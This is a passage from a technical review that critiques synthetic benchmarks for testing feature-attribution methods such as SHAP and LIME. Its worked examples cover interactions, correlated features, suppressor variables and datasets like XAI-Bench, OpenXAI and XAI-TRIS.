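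A second formula added three interactions, including $x_1x_2$ and $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$. An additive student can't represent interactions, so it learns only their average effect for each feature. The features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Averaged over $x_3$, the second term equals $1/(2|x_4|+1)$, which falls from 1 at $x_4=0$ to 1/3 at $x_4=\pm1$, so the curve for $x_4$ gains a sharp peak. The term $x_1x_2$ averages to zero over either feature, so it changes neither feature's curve. The student's disagreement with the network rose from 0.08 to 0.35. The standard deviation of $x_1x_2$ is 1/3, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.35.

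Tan and colleagues compared the student's curves with partial dependence and with SHAP values averaged over all inputs that share a feature value. For independent features, all three methods estimate the same curve. SHAP gives $x_1$ half of $x_1x_2$, but that half averages to zero over $x_2$. The slight differences Tan and colleagues found must therefore come from estimation, although they describe the methods as allocating interactions differently, with every allocation valid. The methods do disagree on single predictions. At $x_1=x_2=1$, SHAP assigns each feature 0.5 for the interaction, while the student assigns neither feature anything for it. The gradient times the input differs even without interactions, because it gives the wrong contribution for curved terms, as LIME did with $x^2$.

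When features are correlated, it is hard to tell whether the network or the explanation has spread an effect across them. In data on bicycle rentals, temperature and "feeling" temperature have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again into an interpretable student model. A bump appeared in the student's curves for both temperatures, although they had used only one to change the data. They attribute this to the explanation spreading the effect over correlated features. But the network may already have spread it, in which case the student represented the network correctly. The curves alone can't show which happened.

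Their results on real data show how much an additive student can miss. The table gives RMSE for rental numbers and loan risk scores, measured against both the true labels and the network's outputs.

| | Rentals, labels | Rentals, network | Loans, labels | Loans, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.38 | – | 1.91 | – |
| Distilled trees | 0.98 | 0.92 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 0.94 | 4.31 | 3.85 |
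| Averaged SHAP values | 1.02 | 0.96 | 5.10 | 4.83 |
| Averaged gradient × input | 1.25 | 1.20 | 6.04 | 5.93 |

Distillation matches the network most closely because it is the only method here trained to do so. But on the rental data, the student's predictions still differ more from the network's than the network's do from the labels. Letting the student use pairs of features cut its error on the labels from 0.98 to 0.60, so interactions between features explain much of the gap.

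Without averaging, each input's own SHAP values add up to predictions with errors of 0.37 and 1.99, almost the same as the network's. This isn't evidence that the values are correct, because any way of dividing the output among the features would add up to equally accurate predictions.

A surrogate can still be a good source of hypotheses. On a set of credit records, the surrogate's curve for the number of months since an applicant last opened an account rose where regulators would expect it to fall. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature in every record and ran the network itself. Its predictions rose for 70% of the records, which confirms that the curve describes the average applicant but also shows that it would be misleading for many others.

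### Flight delays and case-based reasoning

Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), wanted a benchmark that resembles real data without releasing it. They started with 7.6 million European flights from 2019, described by 42 features, and the task of predicting how late each would take off. Their procedure has five steps:

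1. Group similar flights into clusters. Three standard methods disagreed about how many clusters to use, so they chose six, which separated the average delays most clearly.
2. Pick 300 flights at random from each cluster as seeds.
3. Make 100 variants of each seed by adding noise with an average of zero to the continuous features, leaving categories such as airport codes alone. This gives 180,000 flights.
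4. Give each flight a delay drawn at random from the range of delays in its cluster.
5. Train XGBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees, on 144,000 of the flights.

To measure closeness to the original, they compared the distribution of each continuous feature before and after, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 and averaged about 0.10. They contrast this with an average of 0.20 for *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), which also converts real datasets into synthetic ones, though that figure comes from different data. Because the divergence is calculated separately for each feature, shuffling every column independently would give a score of 0 even though it would destroy every relationship among the features and between the features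 and the delay.

The fourth step has a larger consequence. Within a cluster the delay is random, so no feature has any bearing on it, and the features matter only by revealing which cluster a flight belongs to. The data therefore contain no true importance for each feature. Islam and colleagues take theirs from a second model, based on case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by looking up similar old ones. It finds the three most similar flights and averages their delays. XGBoost's global importances $\omega_j$ determine how much each feature counts towards similarity. They then define the contribution of feature $j$ as

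$$\phi_j=\gamma\,x_j\,\omega_j,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\hat y}{\sum_k x_k\omega_k},$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted delay. Suppose two features have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a flight's values are 10 and 30 minutes, and the prediction is 12 minutes. The products are 6 and 12, so $\gamma=2/3$ and the contributions are 4 and 8.

The contributions add up to 12, but the factor $\gamma$ would make any list of numbers add up to 12. The second feature would get two thirds of the credit whatever the model predicted. If the airline recorded that feature in hours, its value would be 0.5 and its share would drop to 3%, while XGBoost's predictions would stay the same. The contributions don't describe the case-based model either, because it averages three neighbours rather than computing a weighted sum of the features.

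This study uses SHAP and LIME to explain XGBoost, so it is a test of the first kind, and it depends on the two models basing their predictions on the same features. Islam and colleagues call the models functionally equivalent because their average errors are close, 0.152 for XGBoost and 0.167 for the case-based model. But any model that identifies the cluster, whichever features it uses, will do about equally well on these data. If delays are spread evenly over a cluster's range, predicting the average of three randomly chosen delays from that cluster gives an error 11% larger than always predicting the middle of the range, which is close to the reported difference of 10%.

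SHAP came out ahead of LIME on all three of their comparisons, though not by much on the first:

- They scored each ranking against the baseline's with nDCG, which gives most credit for getting the top of the list right and has a maximum of 1. SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844. If relevance counts down by one from each feature to the next, a random order of 17 or 42 features would average about 0.83. In the overall ranking there was more agreement at the top, where SHAP found all five of the baseline's leading features and LIME three.
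- They multiplied features by two to six and recorded the change in XGBoost's prediction. SHAP's top five features changed it by 27.0% on average and its bottom five by 16.0%, compared with 20.8% and 18.2% for LIME. Within single clusters LIME did nearly as well as SHAP, and in one it did better.
- They compared how much each feature's values vary with how much its contributions vary, using the coefficient of quartile variation, $(Q_3-Q_1)/(Q_3+Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles. SHAP's contributions matched the data better than LIME's.

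The last comparison favours the baseline by construction, because the baseline's contributions are rescaled feature values. It can also penalise a correct answer. For example, a feature with quartiles of 40 and 60 and an average of 50 has a coefficient of 0.2. If the feature's weight is 2, its exact Shapley values have quartiles of −20 and 20, so calculating their coefficient requires dividing by zero. The second comparison doesn't depend on the baseline, but Islam and colleagues had also used it to justify choosing that baseline, and SHAP scored about as well on it as the baseline did.

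The benchmark's flights have realistic values and real combinations of categories, which random formulas lack, but nobody can verify the feature importances, either in the data or in XGBoost. A test of the second kind could have kept the realistic inputs by distilling XGBoost into an additive student on the original flights, relabelling them with the student's predictions, and running SHAP and LIME on the student. Fidelity would then measure the test's realism, meaning how closely the student resembles the model people use. Judging by the rental data, a student made of single-feature curves might resemble it poorly, and adding pairs of features would again require deciding how to divide an interaction between its features.

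## Training a black box on tables generated from a known formula

Researchers who want to test explainers on a real black box can keep the model and make up the data. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Draw the features at random from a known distribution.
2. Compute a label for each row from a formula that uses only some of the features.
3. Train a neural network or a large ensemble of trees on the rows.
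4. Run explainers on the trained model and compare their scores with the formula.

Cortez and Embrechts used this approach as early as 2013 to test methods that vary a model's inputs and record how its output changes. Guidotti's random formulas can also supply the labels. The weak point is between steps 2 and 4, because the importances come from the formula but the explainer queries only the trained model.

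### Four datasets for local explanations

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced four datasets that later benchmarks have borrowed from. Three of them have ten independent features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The probability that the label is 1 is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a score. If the other label has a weight of 1, $s$ is the log-odds.

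| Dataset | Score $s$ | True features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $x_1x_2$ | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$ | 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2x_1)+2\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4}$ | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | Orange skin on features 2–5, or nonlinear additive on features 6–9, depending on $x_1$ | 1 to 5, or 1 and 6 to 9 |

In the XOR data, an input with $x_1=x_2=2$ has a score of 4, so its label is 1 with a probability of 98%. If one of the two values changes sign, the probability drops to 2%, and if both are zero, it is 50%. Neither feature predicts the label on its own. The ground truth for all three inputs is "features 1 and 2", without sizes or signs, whereas exact Shapley values on the log-odds would give each of the two features 2 for the first input, −2 for the second and 0 for the third. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the ground truth in the first three datasets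 is the same for every input. This makes it a global list of relevant features, yet researchers use it to grade local explanations.

The switch data come closer to a local truth. Half the rows take $x_1$ from a bell curve centred at 3 and get their labels from features 2 to 5. The other half take it from a curve centred at −3 and use features 6 to 9. (*Learning to Explain* reverses this pairing in one place.) An explainer that ranks feature 7 highly is therefore right only about rows from the second curve. Akhavan Rahnama points out that the two curves meet around zero, where all the features could count as important. But only about 0.6% of rows have an $x_1$ within 0.5 of zero, and even a row at 0.5 is 20 times as likely to come from the curve centred at 3 as from the other. The larger limitation is that all rows within each half still share the same list of important features.

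Feature 1 is on both lists because it decides which formula applies, and listing it makes it possible to catch explainers that wrongly leave it out. Chen and colleagues' explainer, L2X, trains one network to choose a few features for each input and a second network to predict the output from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) warns that explainers of this type omit features involved in control flow. In the switch data, the first network can use $x_1$ to make its choice but pass on only features 2 to 5. That choice reveals which formula applies, so the second network doesn't need $x_1$, and the explanation omits it.

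### Shapley values from a known distribution

None of these lists shows how much each feature mattered. XAI-Bench, the software library that accompanies *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, calculates this from the distribution of the features instead of the formula for the labels.

For the refused loan applicant, one of the values that the Shapley formula needs is the average output for people with exactly her debt and her income. A real table may contain nobody else like that, so one has to estimate the value, often badly. If the features follow a multivariate bell curve with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, there is no need to look for matching people. Let block 2 be the known features, with values $x_2$, and block 1 the unknown ones. Given $x_2$, block 1 also follows a bell curve, with

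$$\mu^*=\mu_1+\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2-\mu_2),\qquad \Sigma^*=\Sigma_{11}-\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}.$$

For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the distribution of $x_1$ given $x_2$ has mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The XAI-Bench paper has a plus sign instead of a minus sign in its formula for $\Sigma^*$, which would mean that learning someone's income makes us less certain about their debt. This is presumably a misprint, but the same error in the code would give wrong Shapley values for most nonlinear models.

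XAI-Bench can then draw samples from this distribution, run the trained model on them and average the outputs. The distribution is exact, but the average has sampling error.

These Shapley values are computed from the trained model's outputs, so the blame problem doesn't arise even if the model didn't learn the formula. But they also depend on how the features are correlated. In the earlier example, the network output this year's income, $x_1$, and ignored last year's income, $x_2$. The correlation was 0.99, and the applicant's values were 1.2 and 1.0. Given only $x_2$, the expected output is 0.99. The Shapley values are therefore $\tfrac12(1.2+0.21)=0.705$ for this year's income and $\tfrac12(0.99+0)=0.495$ for last year's, which the network doesn't use.

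The library also offers an "interventional" version, which treats the features as independent and gives 1.2 and 0. Liu and colleagues, who developed the library, recommend this version for explaining why a model refused a loan. Yet their main definitions use the correlated version, so by their own advice a bank should not rely on the ground-truth values those definitions produce to explain a refusal.

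They varied the distribution of the features, their correlation, the label function (linear, piecewise linear, piecewise constant or nonlinear additive) and the model (linear regression, decision tree or neural network). The table shows part of their results for a neural network trained on nonlinear additive data with a correlation of 0.5. The first column is the correlation between the explainer's scores and the exact Shapley values. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores and the change in output when each feature is replaced by a value predicted from the other features. Monotonicity measures whether the features' effects follow the explainer's order as the features are added.

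| Explainer | Exact Shapley | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |

SHAPR beats SHAP here, whereas Carmichael and Scheirer found the reverse. At least part of the reason is that this ground truth, unlike theirs, assigns importance to correlated features. breakDown, which adds features greedily by the size of their effect, is worst by one measure and best by monotonicity, but monotonicity hardly separates any explainer from random scores. The L2X result is weak evidence about the method, because Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 rows and its inventors had used a million.

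Faithfulness generally fell as the correlation increased. On the linear data, most explainers scored above 0.9 with independent features, but LIME's score dropped by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. MAPLE stayed fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data. Liu and colleagues treat drops in faithfulness as failures of the explainers, but the output changes used to score the explainers also depend on the correlation. In the example with two incomes, replacing $x_1$ with the value that $x_2$ predicts changes the output by only 0.21, while the interventional Shapley value stays at 1.2. An explainer that computed interventional values perfectly would therefore lose faithfulness as the correlation rose.

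The same method works without a label formula. To imitate a table of wine ratings, Liu and colleagues measured the covariances of its 11 features, generated synthetic wines from a multivariate normal distribution with those covariances, and rated each one based on the most similar real wines. For a decision tree trained on this synthetic data, the correlations with the exact Shapley values were 0.945 for SHAPR, 0.825 for SHAP and 0.745 for LIME. The method preserves the linear correlations between features but replaces their real distribution with a normal one.

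### Clusters with their own relevant features

OpenXAI's synthetic data are meant to provide a local truth in a different way. The rows form several clusters, each with its own weights and its own mask of zeros and ones. A row's label depends on a weighted sum of only the features with a 1 in its cluster's mask. The truth is the same for every row in a cluster but can vary between clusters.

OpenXAI proves that the most accurate model for such data will follow the true explanation in each cluster if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has a single true explanation.

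Akhavan Rahnama presents a counterexample with two features, four clusters and a trained neural network. The mask for the top-left cluster marks the horizontal feature as irrelevant. But the nearest part of the network's decision boundary separates that cluster from its neighbour along the horizontal feature, so the network is using it.

Even a perfect model can rely on a feature that the mask leaves out. Suppose there are two clusters, centred at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and both masks keep only $x_2$. In the left cluster, the label is 1 when $x_2$ is positive, and in the right cluster, it is 1 when $x_2$ is negative. A model has to use $x_1$ to determine which rule applies. For an input at $(-3,1)$, moving $x_1$ to 3 reverses the label, and so does moving $x_2$ to −1. This is the XOR dataset again, and the Shapley values split the credit equally between the two features, although the mask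 gives $x_1$ none.

The mask is still right about small changes, since moving $x_1$ slightly within a cluster has no effect, and a gradient method would give the same result. SHAP replaces values with ones from other rows, often from other clusters, so it correctly reports an effect that counts as an error under the mask. The theorem also doesn't cover the space between the clusters. There is hardly any data there, so equally accurate models can differ in that space, and both LIME and SHAP may query it. The switch data avoid the conflict by counting the switching feature as important.

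### A controlled benchmark from 2026

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, returns to truths computed from the label formula, this time with a number for every feature. There are three tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Every class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of the first five features. The other two tasks use these scores:

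- Sparse: $\sin x_0+x_1^2$, $\;x_2x_3+x_4$ and $\cos(x_0+x_1)+x_3^2$.
- Interaction: $x_0x_1+x_2$, $\;x_3x_4+x_5$ and $x_0x_3+x_1x_4$.

For the linear task, the true importance of feature $j$ for class $c$ is $|W_{cj}(x_j-\bar x_j)|$, the absolute value of its Shapley value, where $W_{cj}$ is the feature's weight in the class score. For the other two tasks, Katakam raises and lowers each feature by 0.0001, measures the slope of the true score, and multiplies it by the feature's value. In every task, Katakam then rescales the true importances to add up to 1.

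The two kinds of truth measure different things. If $x_0=2$, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$, the slopes of $x_0x_1+x_2$ are 0.5, 2 and 1. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives 1, so the stated truth is that all three features are equally important. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The stated truth counts the product $x_0x_1$ twice, as LIME's slopes do, so an explainer that computed exact Shapley values would lose marks.

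For each explainer, the table gives the average rank correlation with the true importances and the share of total importance it assigns to features whose true importance is zero. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own explainer, multiplies the gradient by a matrix built from the gradients of all the training rows, which removes directions that rarely affect the output. It then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average.

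| Explainer | Rank: linear | Rank: sparse | Rank: interaction | Zero share: linear | Zero share: sparse | Zero share: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
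| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |

These rank correlations understate how well the explainers did. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a true importance of exactly zero, so they tie for last place. An explainer gives them small but different numbers, and any order it puts them in lowers the rank correlation. An explainer that ranked the five relevant features perfectly would still score only 0.76. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 and LIME's 0.696 are close to that limit. In the sparse task, each class's score uses only two or three features. If the true importances cover only the winning class's score, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.62, so SHAP and AGOP-IxG did well. These limits don't explain LIME's poor results on the nonlinear tasks, because the other explainers faced them too.

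### Synthetic loan applicants

Such tests matter to financial supervisors because lenders already use SHAP to explain credit models. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, built such a test at the Banco de España, Spain's central bank. They generated 250 tables, each with 50,000 to 150,000 applicants and a default rate of 3% to 7%.

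They first label each applicant as a defaulter or not, then draw each feature from one distribution for defaulters and another for everyone else. Four settings between 0 and 1 control how informative a feature is: how much the two distributions overlap, how many values receive random noise, how many are moved to other applicants, and how many are deleted. The true ranking orders the features by the sum of their four settings, from lowest (most important) to highest.

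This ranking is a convention and may not match how useful the features are in the data. A feature with complete overlap and no other damage has a sum of 1.0, but it can't help predict who will default. A feature with an overlap of 0.5 and settings of 0.2 each for noise, misplaced values and deletions has a sum of 1.1. The rule ranks the useless feature above the useful one because its sum is lower, though the ranges chosen for the settings may have prevented pairs like this. The rule also scores each feature separately, but some features help a model only in combination with others and may be unrelated to the label on their own.

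The additive scores for naive Bayes would have been a better ground truth. If the features are independent within each group, as naive Bayes assumes, these scores give each applicant her own feature contributions.

Alonso and Carbó trained XGBoost and a neural network, then compared the feature rankings from SHAP and permutation importance with their own ranking. SHAP was more accurate overall, especially for XGBoost, but the results varied considerably with the data and the model. They used different versions of SHAP for the two models, so its advantage on XGBoost may come from the version of SHAP or from the model. They also acknowledge that their features are only weakly correlated, unlike those in real credit portfolios, and that both methods assume independent features. The test therefore leaves out more strongly correlated features, which are likely to cause problems for both methods.

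In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) used a much smaller loan table, with 54 applicants described by job status, credit score and debt ratio. A polynomial determines who gets a loan. Under the formula as printed, an applicant with no job, the worst credit score and debt payments above 75% of income would get one, probably because of another wrong sign. To get the ground-truth explanations, they ran LIME's last step, the linear fit, on points from the generated data. The test therefore checks LIME's sampling and the network, but not whether a linear fit is a good explanation.

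LIME put the correct feature in second place 32% of the time and got the whole order right 17.9% of the time. Guessing the order of three features would give 33% and 17%. Amiri and colleagues also made two large tables about energy use in transport, but the units of those results are unclear because one average, 2.88, is too large to be a proportion.

### What test accuracy says about the learned formula

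When the ground truth comes from the label formula, researchers have to show that the model learned that formula, usually by pointing to high accuracy. Alonso and Carbó took care to train accurate models for this reason. Katakam and Amiri and colleagues went further and scored explanations only for rows that the model classified correctly.

A model's accuracy is hard to interpret unless one knows the best accuracy possible, which one can calculate from the formula. In the XOR data, the labels are so random that a perfect model would be right only about 63% of the time, so a tester who required 90% would reject a network that had learned the formula exactly.

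The nonlinear additive data have the opposite problem. The term $-100\sin(2x_1)$ ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms usually add up to less than 10. A model that used only $x_1$ would get about 99% of the labels right, less than half a percentage point below a perfect model. A correct explanation of that model would be marked as a failure because the model ignores three of the four true features. Restricting the test to correctly classified rows wouldn't help, because the model would classify nearly every row correctly.

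In Katakam's interaction task, the networks reached 84.0% accuracy on test rows and 100% on training rows. Perfect accuracy on noisy training labels is a typical sign of overfitting, but Katakam concludes that the missing 16% is irreducible noise and not a fault of the model. Based on the three scores and the size of the noise, an estimated 12% of rows have labels changed by noise, so a perfect model would reach about 88% on both sets. The networks scored lower than that on test rows and higher on training rows, so they must have memorised labels that the formula doesn't explain.

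To overfit, a network probably has to use the irrelevant features, since they help tell one row from another. The zero shares in the table are therefore correct for the formula but may be wrong for the network. The plain gradient method assigns 54% of the importance to these features, and some of that may correctly describe an overfitted network. AGOP-IxG filters out rare gradient directions, which would bring its explanations closer to the formula and could take them further from the network. Closer agreement with the formula raises the benchmark score, even if the user wants to know what the network does.

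The networks that Amiri and colleagues trained on the loan table were 100% accurate, but this was measured on the same 54 applicants used for training. Each feature takes only four whole-number values, so even perfect accuracy on every whole-number input wouldn't determine the output for a credit score of 1.5. If LIME's variants fall between the whole numbers, it is explaining parts of the function that no label constrained.

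A more direct check is to compare the model's probabilities with the formula's on new rows, and to see whether both change in the same way when one feature changes. A network that used only $x_1$ would fail on rows where $\sin(2x_1)$ is close to zero, because the other three features decide the label there. This check is easiest when the features are independent, because changing one value then doesn't produce an implausible row.

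## Data with a feature that helps the prediction but is unrelated to the target

Katakam's overfitted networks probably used irrelevant features because they had memorised noise. But when features are correlated, even a perfect model may need a feature that is unrelated to the target.

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but blood pressure also rises with age. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give an example like this in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Let $z$ be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for everyone else, and let $n$ be the effect of age on blood pressure, which is independent of $z$. A model has to predict $y$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$:

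$$x_1=z+n,\qquad x_2=n,\qquad y=z.$$

The age effect $x_2$ is unrelated to the disease. Blood pressure $x_1$ predicts the disease imperfectly, because a high reading may come from the disease or from old age. But the model $f=x_1-x_2=z+n-n=z$ always predicts the disease correctly. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another feature.

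A patient with $z=1$ and $n=2$ has $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$. The model's weighted terms are 3 and −2, and changing $x_2$ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3. The age effect is therefore important under model-based ground truth but has zero importance under data-based ground truth. The blame problem doesn't cause this disagreement, because the model has learned the task perfectly.

A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the best possible classifier for two features whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, where only $x_1$ contains the signal. The weights have the ratio

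$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

With the variances in their plots (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the unrelated feature gets a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the informative one. This weight is justified because adding the feature raises the best possible accuracy from 87% to 97%. They also show that permutation importance and a simple deletion test assign importance to the suppressor whenever $c$ isn't zero. An explainer that did the same would therefore pass a deletion test.

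### Linear images with a distractor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) that people read an importance score as a statement about the target. For example, a doctor who sees that a model relied on a patient's age will conclude that age has something to do with the disease. The paper therefore proposes that a feature $X_d$ can be important only if it is statistically dependent on the target $Y$ ($X_d\not\perp Y$). An explainer may leave out some dependent features, because the model may not use them all, but it shouldn't mark any other feature as important.

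They tested this on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels,

$$\mathbf x=\lambda_1\,y\,\mathbf a+\lambda_2\,\rho\,\mathbf d+\lambda_3\,\boldsymbol\eta.$$

The class $y$ is −1 or 1, and the pattern $\mathbf a$ places the class signal in two blobs, at the upper left and lower left. The distractor $\mathbf d$ has blobs at the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ is a new random number in each image. The last term adds correlated noise to every pixel. The upper right blob contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to estimate $\rho$ and clean up the upper left. (The artificial data of Hooker and colleagues have almost the same formula, and their twelve uninformative features are suppressors too.)

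Wilming and colleagues gave the signal a weight $\lambda_1$ of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 and split the rest equally between distractor and noise. For each weight they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained logistic regressions on 800 images and tested them on the other 200. Test accuracy was 50% with no signal and nearly perfect at a weight of 0.08.

They scored explainers with two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen unrelated pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is the share of signal pixels among those scoring above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of the unrelated pixels fall below it. An explainer loses little on this second measure for missing signal pixels, but it scores lower for highlighting unrelated ones.

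LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, no matter how strong the signal was. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers, did moderately well. Permutation importance and LRP also assigned more importance to the upper right blob, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left one, which contains only the signal.

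A method called Pattern and its relatives performed best, approaching a perfect score at the strongest signal. Pattern replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the blood-pressure example, the output is $z$, so Pattern gives $x_1$ a score of $\mathrm{Cov}(z+n,z)=1$ and $x_2$ a score of $\mathrm{Cov}(n,z)=0$.

Pattern's success was almost guaranteed, because in these linear data a pixel is related to the class exactly when its covariance with the class is nonzero, and an accurate model's output closely follows the class. The second-place result is a bigger problem for the test, which was meant to evaluate explanations of a model. The plain correlation between each pixel and the class label beat SHAP and LIME, even though it doesn't use the model and would give the same scores for any model, including a broken one.

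The study also tested the model's own weights, which highlighted the upper right blob too. So the weights fail this test, even though they are the most secure ground truth for a linear model and can be read directly from its formula. But suppressors may not explain all of LIME's low score. LIME's surrogate for a linear model should rank the pixels much as the weights do, yet on single images the weights of a one-layer network scored better than LIME. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods explained slightly different versions of the logistic regression, but LIME's explanations probably also contained other errors.

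Another weakness of the methods related to Pattern is that their maps for single images closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image being explained. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these maps. This does no harm here, because the truth is the same for every image, but a patient who wants to know about her own diagnosis would get nearly the same explanation as every other patient.

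### XAI-TRIS and the edge detectors

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems in *XAI-TRIS*. They used images of 64 × 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The ground truth is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. There are four problems, each with 40,000 images:

| Problem | What distinguishes the classes | Signal weight, white noise | Signal weight, smoothed noise |
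|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied into the background | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Moving | A T or an L, anywhere and in any of four rotations | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| XOR | A T and an L, both brighter or both darker in one class, one of each in the other | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the linear and multiplicative problems, both places count as important in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

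The backgrounds are white noise (every pixel is independent), smoothed noise (neighbouring pixels are similar), or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a model can use the pixels around a shape to estimate the background behind it and subtract it. The models evidently benefited from this. On the linear problem, logistic regression was 100% accurate with smoothed noise and 89.7% accurate with white noise, even though the signal was weaker in the smoothed images.

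Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all four problems, plus logistic regression on the linear problem. They chose signal weights that gave at least 80% test accuracy, and ran sixteen explainers on images that the models classified correctly. For comparison, they added four "explanations" that ignore the model: random numbers, the image itself, and two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters.

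In most cases, the explainers did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. Suppressors may not be the only cause, because the table shows that the signal was also weaker in the smoothed images in every problem except XOR, where its weight stayed the same. In the XOR and moving problems, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explainer on smoothed backgrounds. No explainer was best throughout, and explanations often differed greatly between networks that solved the same problem about equally well.

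These comparisons use the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the explainer's importance onto the true pixels. Clark and colleagues divide it by the largest distance between two pixels and subtract the result from 1. A poor explanation can still score high on this scale. For example, a map that spread importance evenly over the whole image would score more than 0.7 against a small shape in the centre. They also report precision, which takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the shapes contain and measures the share that lie inside the shapes. By that measure, most explainers beat the four baselines in most settings. The claim by Clark and colleagues that popular explainers often fail to outperform random numbers and edge detectors therefore depends partly on the measure.

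LIME did badly on every problem with these images. It did better on the 8 × 8 images for which Clark and colleagues originally designed the benchmark, so image size probably contributed to its poor performance.

The edge detector succeeds because a tetromino on a smooth background is almost the only thing in the image with a sharp edge. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, found that the advantage disappears in brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges are less clear. Clark and colleagues think the filter's success counts against the explainers. It also counts against the benchmark, because the filter has no access to the network and so can't be explaining it.

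### The definition fails on XOR

The XOR images show a problem with defining a feature as important only if it depends on the target. In each class, the T is brighter than the background in half the images and darker in the other half, so the value of any single pixel in the T gives no information about the class. The same is true of the L. By this definition, none of the 4,096 pixels is important, although the networks classify these images almost perfectly.

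Clark and colleagues' ground truth for this problem doesn't agree with the earlier definition, although they state that it does. It does meet a looser condition in their introduction, which also admits features that are associated with the target "by construction". Wilming and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, noting that the information about the class may lie entirely in the dependencies between features, but they left that case to future work.

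Gjølbye and colleagues combine XOR with a suppressor. They draw independent $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$, set the label to the sign of $s_1s_2$, and give the model

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. If $s_1=2$, $s_2=1$ and $d=1$, the derivatives of this product with respect to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, 2 and 1, so a gradient method assigns the suppressor $x_3$ as much importance as $x_1$. The paper's own explainer, PatternLocal, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, then replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the surrogate's output, calculated from training examples near the input. For $x_3$ this covariance is proportional to $1-2+1=0$, so PatternLocal assigns it zero importance.

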